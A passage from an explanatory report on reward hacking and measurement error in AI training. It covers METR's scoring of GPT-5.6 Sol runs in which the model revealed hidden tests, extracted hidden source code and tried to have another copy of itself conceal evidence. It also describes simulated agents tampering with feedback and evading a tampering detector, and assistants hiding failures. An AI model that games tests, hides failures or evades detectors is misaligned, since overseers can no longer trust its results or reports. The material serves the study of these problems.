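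The developer repeats the regrading at several stages of training to compare error rates. The false-positive rate is more informative than the share of approved outputs that are wrong, because that share also depends on how often the model succeeds. Suppose a verifier approves every good output and 10% of bad ones. If the model succeeds on 20% of tasks, 29% of the approvals are wrong, but if it succeeds on 80%, only 2% are. If the false-positive rate rises on the same tasks, a larger share of the model's failures are of a kind the verifier misses.

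Redwood Research's test for accidental grading of the chain of thought changes only that text and compares the rewards. The same method would work for other inputs, such as a compliment to the reader. Redwood notes that a grader's scores may vary even when nothing changes, so the developer has to measure that variation first. If the difference between two scorings has a standard deviation of 0.1, a true shift of 0.01 needs about 400 pairs to reach two standard errors. A shift shows that the input affects the reward, but not that the model has learned to exploit that effect.

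When reports are missing, the developer needs a separate record of what happened. In the earlier backup example, the supervisor could inspect the backups themselves. The agent that withheld every failure left 28 of 100 nights without an entry, including all 10 failures. If 28 entries had gone missing at random, the chance that they would include all 10 failures would be less than one in a million.

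All four checks can produce results that fit both explanations:

| Result | Deceptive explanation | Innocent explanation | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better-informed grader rejects what the evaluator keeps approving | The model hides its failures | The evaluator never had the relevant evidence | Did the model's own actions remove the evidence? |
| The false-positive rate rises during training | The model has learned to exploit a weakness | The outputs have become unfamiliar to the evaluator | Do the errors disappear when a suspected trigger is removed? |
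| Adding only a compliment raises the reward | Someone planted the preference | Raters honestly like compliments | Which raters supplied the labels? |
| Missing reports cluster around failures | The agent withholds them | The fault that stopped the task also stopped the log | Does the pattern persist when a separate machine keeps the log? |

Some experimental evidence supports the innocent explanation for a rising error rate. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size on the same preference data. The models were about equally accurate on familiar text, but they agreed less and less about how to rank summaries as reinforcement learning changed the policy that wrote them.

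### Three ways to score a cheating run

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had to decide how to score runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated (METR, 2026). The scores were used to evaluate the model, not train it, but a false score raises the same problem in either case. METR was estimating Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time.

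METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

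| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | What the choice assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol could not have solved those tasks honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | On tasks of a given length, Sol was as likely to be capable of an honest solution when it cheated as when it didn't |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Sol could have solved those tasks honestly, or exploiting the test is part of the ability being measured |

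The way a developer counts runs with cheating can change the measured success rate considerably. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks, with 20 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 50 runs with cheating. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the developer discards those runs, and 70% if they count as successes. The right measure of its honest ability is 20% if the model cheats only when it is stuck, but 40% is closer if it cheats whether or not it is stuck.

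Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which explains the very wide interval. METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure. This gives a cautious estimate only if METR caught all the cheating, because any it missed would still count as success.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art based instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. A better estimate would need new runs in which the model can't reach the hidden tests, because no rule for scoring the old runs can show what Sol would have done without cheating.

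### Raters and reward models that err together

The remedy depends on the kind of error. A developer who knows a verifier's fixed error rates can correct for them, and one who suspects poisoned labels can limit how much the most influential comparisons affect training. Software that records missing rewards as zeros needs to mark them as missing instead. When raters make independent mistakes, the remedy is to add more raters.

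If five raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the probability that at least three are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

If five raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 94% of the time. A majority vote doesn't help on questions where all five share a blind spot. Suppose all raters are wrong on the same 10% of questions, err independently on the rest, and are each still right 80% of the time overall. The majority of five is then right about 89% of the time, and adding more raters can't raise that above 90%.

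Judges' errors usually overlap without being identical. If *J* judges' errors are equally large and have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces the error as much as averaging this many independent judges:

*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)

Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors, at which adding more models could never raise the equivalent number above 1.8. They measured the errors against another learned model, so that model's mistakes may have made the panel's errors look more alike than they were.

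An ensemble of reward models applies the same idea during training. Several models score each response, and the policy's reward is the average or median score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of five-member ensemble for choosing the best of several summaries. When the members came from separately pretrained language models, the chosen summaries beat the original policy's 90% of the time. The rate was 87.3% when the members shared their pretraining, and single reward models averaged 85.3%.

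Ensembles of reward models didn't correct the biases that all their members shared. In one preference dataset, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were in list format. After training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Training against another ensemble doubled the length of summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can all make the same mistake on text unlike their training data, so their agreement there is weak evidence of quality.

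Newer results are similar. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an ensemble of evaluators made the reward smoother, but late in training the reward kept rising while accuracy on maths problems fell. In Afrin and Shihab's tests with small models, averaging five judges' scores produced somewhat better choices of answer than using a typical single judge, and overrated the chosen answers less. But averaging led to a correct choice for only 10% of problems, although about 37% had at least one correct candidate. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges clearly did better.

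### Decoupled approval

More judges can't stop an agent from changing the scores after the judges give them. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for this problem that builds on the idea behind the decoupled-feedback theorem. At each step, the agent independently draws two actions from its policy. It carries out one and asks the evaluator to score the other, and training updates the policy only on the scored action.

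Suppose the evaluator scores honest work 1 and pressing a certain button 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to the score the agent receives. The agent chooses each action half the time.

| Training method | Average score for honest work | Average score for pressing the button |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator scores the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| The evaluator scores a separately drawn action | 6 | 5 |

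With decoupling, the button still inflates half of all scores, but it inflates both actions' scores equally, so honest work keeps its advantage of 1.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated world where an agent collects apples. Movable blocks store the agent's feedback, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing them. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes. An agent that learned from approval of the action it had just taken tampered in 18%, and the decoupled version in 6%. An agent whose rewards were out of its reach also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so the decoupled agent's remaining tampering was probably accidental.

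Most of the improvement came from using approval, before decoupling was added. The evaluator's approval already takes an action's later consequences into account, so the agent optimises one step at a time and gains nothing by creating future chances to tamper. Shah and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which short-sighted training with approval prevented language model agents from learning multi-step reward hacks.

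The guarantee for decoupled approval assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every score. It fails for an action that raises only its own score, as when an assistant persuades its supervisor that persuasion is good. The method also needs an evaluator who can accurately judge actions that the agent hasn't taken, and an evaluator who honestly prefers flattery would still teach the model to flatter. In the experiment, the evaluator was a network trained on the true rewards, so the results don't show how well people would do.

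### Quantilisation

Quantilisation limits how much an agent gains from rare, extreme errors. Suppose an agent has 1,000 options with true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one worthless option falsely shows the highest reward. An agent that maximises observed reward picks the worthless option. A quantilising agent picks at random among the roughly 32 options with an observed reward of at least 0.968. It picks the worthless one about 3% of the time and otherwise earns at least 0.968, so its average true reward is at least about 0.94.

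Everitt and colleagues prove a general limit for agents that can stay in any state and have plenty of good ones. If *q* of *n* states are corrupt, the regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(*q*/*n*))²

This is about 0.06 when 0.1% of states are corrupt, but 0.53 when 10% are. The random choice helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximising agent prefers. Everitt and colleagues note that randomising would achieve nothing if corruption affected states at random. The agent also has to choose among different sources of reward, because choosing at random among many routes to the same broken sensor doesn't help.

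*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) gives a toy example of the problem that quantilisation addresses. About 2.3% of the candidates that passed a safety filter were unsafe, but their learned reward was sometimes far too high. When the highest-scoring of 8,192 candidates was chosen, it was unsafe 99.96% of the time, and the average true reward fell from about 0.786 to 0.200. A random choice among the candidates that passed would have been unsafe about 2% of the time.

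Picking at random is only as safe as the set of options, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted set would come from. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) warns that an agent kept close to an approximation of a trusted policy may still stray from the trusted policy itself. In a toy example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the output that the faulty score overrated most was already common, and a method that allowed only limited changes still cut the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.04. Shah and colleagues also expect weaker optimisation to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile.

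Two recent theoretical papers propose ways to limit the damage while giving up less performance. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that choosing the best of many responses eventually leads to reward hacking, and offers a more pessimistic method whose performance doesn't decline as the number of responses grows. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) gives a variant that provably eliminates reward hacking when quality is measured by how often a response wins a pairwise comparison.

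### Fresh labels on current outputs

If a reward model has become unreliable because the policy now writes differently, developers can ask people to compare the policy's current outputs and retrain the reward model on those comparisons. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, new comparisons between lists and ordinary answers might have corrected the drift toward lists. They didn't test this, so their finding that reward models disagree more about newer outputs supports relabelling only indirectly.

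Fresh labels don't help if the raters still can't see the problem. Users who can't see a booking error will keep approving the false claim that the booking succeeded. In Hahm and colleagues' alignment tampering experiment, the labels were already fresh, and new ones would have helped only if the comparisons had included good responses without the bias.

### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

A developer who mistakes deception for noise may lose the only evidence of it by averaging the grades. Suppose five graders judge an assistant that hid a failure. Four read its summary and approve, while the fifth opens the log and rejects the run. A majority vote approves it. If the assistant had admitted the failure, perhaps two of the five would have approved. Averaging the approvals gives a reward of 0.8 for hiding the failure and 0.4 for admitting it, so training reinforces hiding.

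The opposite mistake is to punish an honest error as if it were deception. Suppose an assistant reports its failures, and a developer who suspects sabotage deducts 5 points for each one. The developer deducts 20 points for a hidden failure but finds only 10% of them, so hiding a failure loses the assistant 2 points on average. Hiding scores better than reporting whenever the chance of detection is below 25%. If the developer deducts nothing for reported failures, reporting scores better at any chance of detection, and the assistant can still earn more by succeeding.

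Automated detectors make it easy to punish honest behaviour by mistake. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) reports that its reward-hacking detectors found 81.7% of cases and that 78.4% of their alarms were correct. The share of correct alarms falls as hacking becomes rarer. If 20% of the test episodes contained hacking, only about 13% of the same detectors' alarms would be correct in a setting where 1% of episodes contained it.

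Penalising an agent for detected tampering can teach it to hide the tampering, even when the detector is accurate. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught every episode of tampering by an agent it had not seen before. They then trained a new agent, penalising it and ending the episode whenever the detector found tampering. The new agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. This agent had an incentive to tamper, so the experiment doesn't show an honest agent becoming deceptive. The penalty did reduce tampering, from 6% to 2%, for an agent that gained nothing by tampering because its rewards were out of its reach.

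Success at removing visible misbehaviour is hard to interpret for the same reason. METR took the openness of Sol's misbehaviour as a good sign that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. But in some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.
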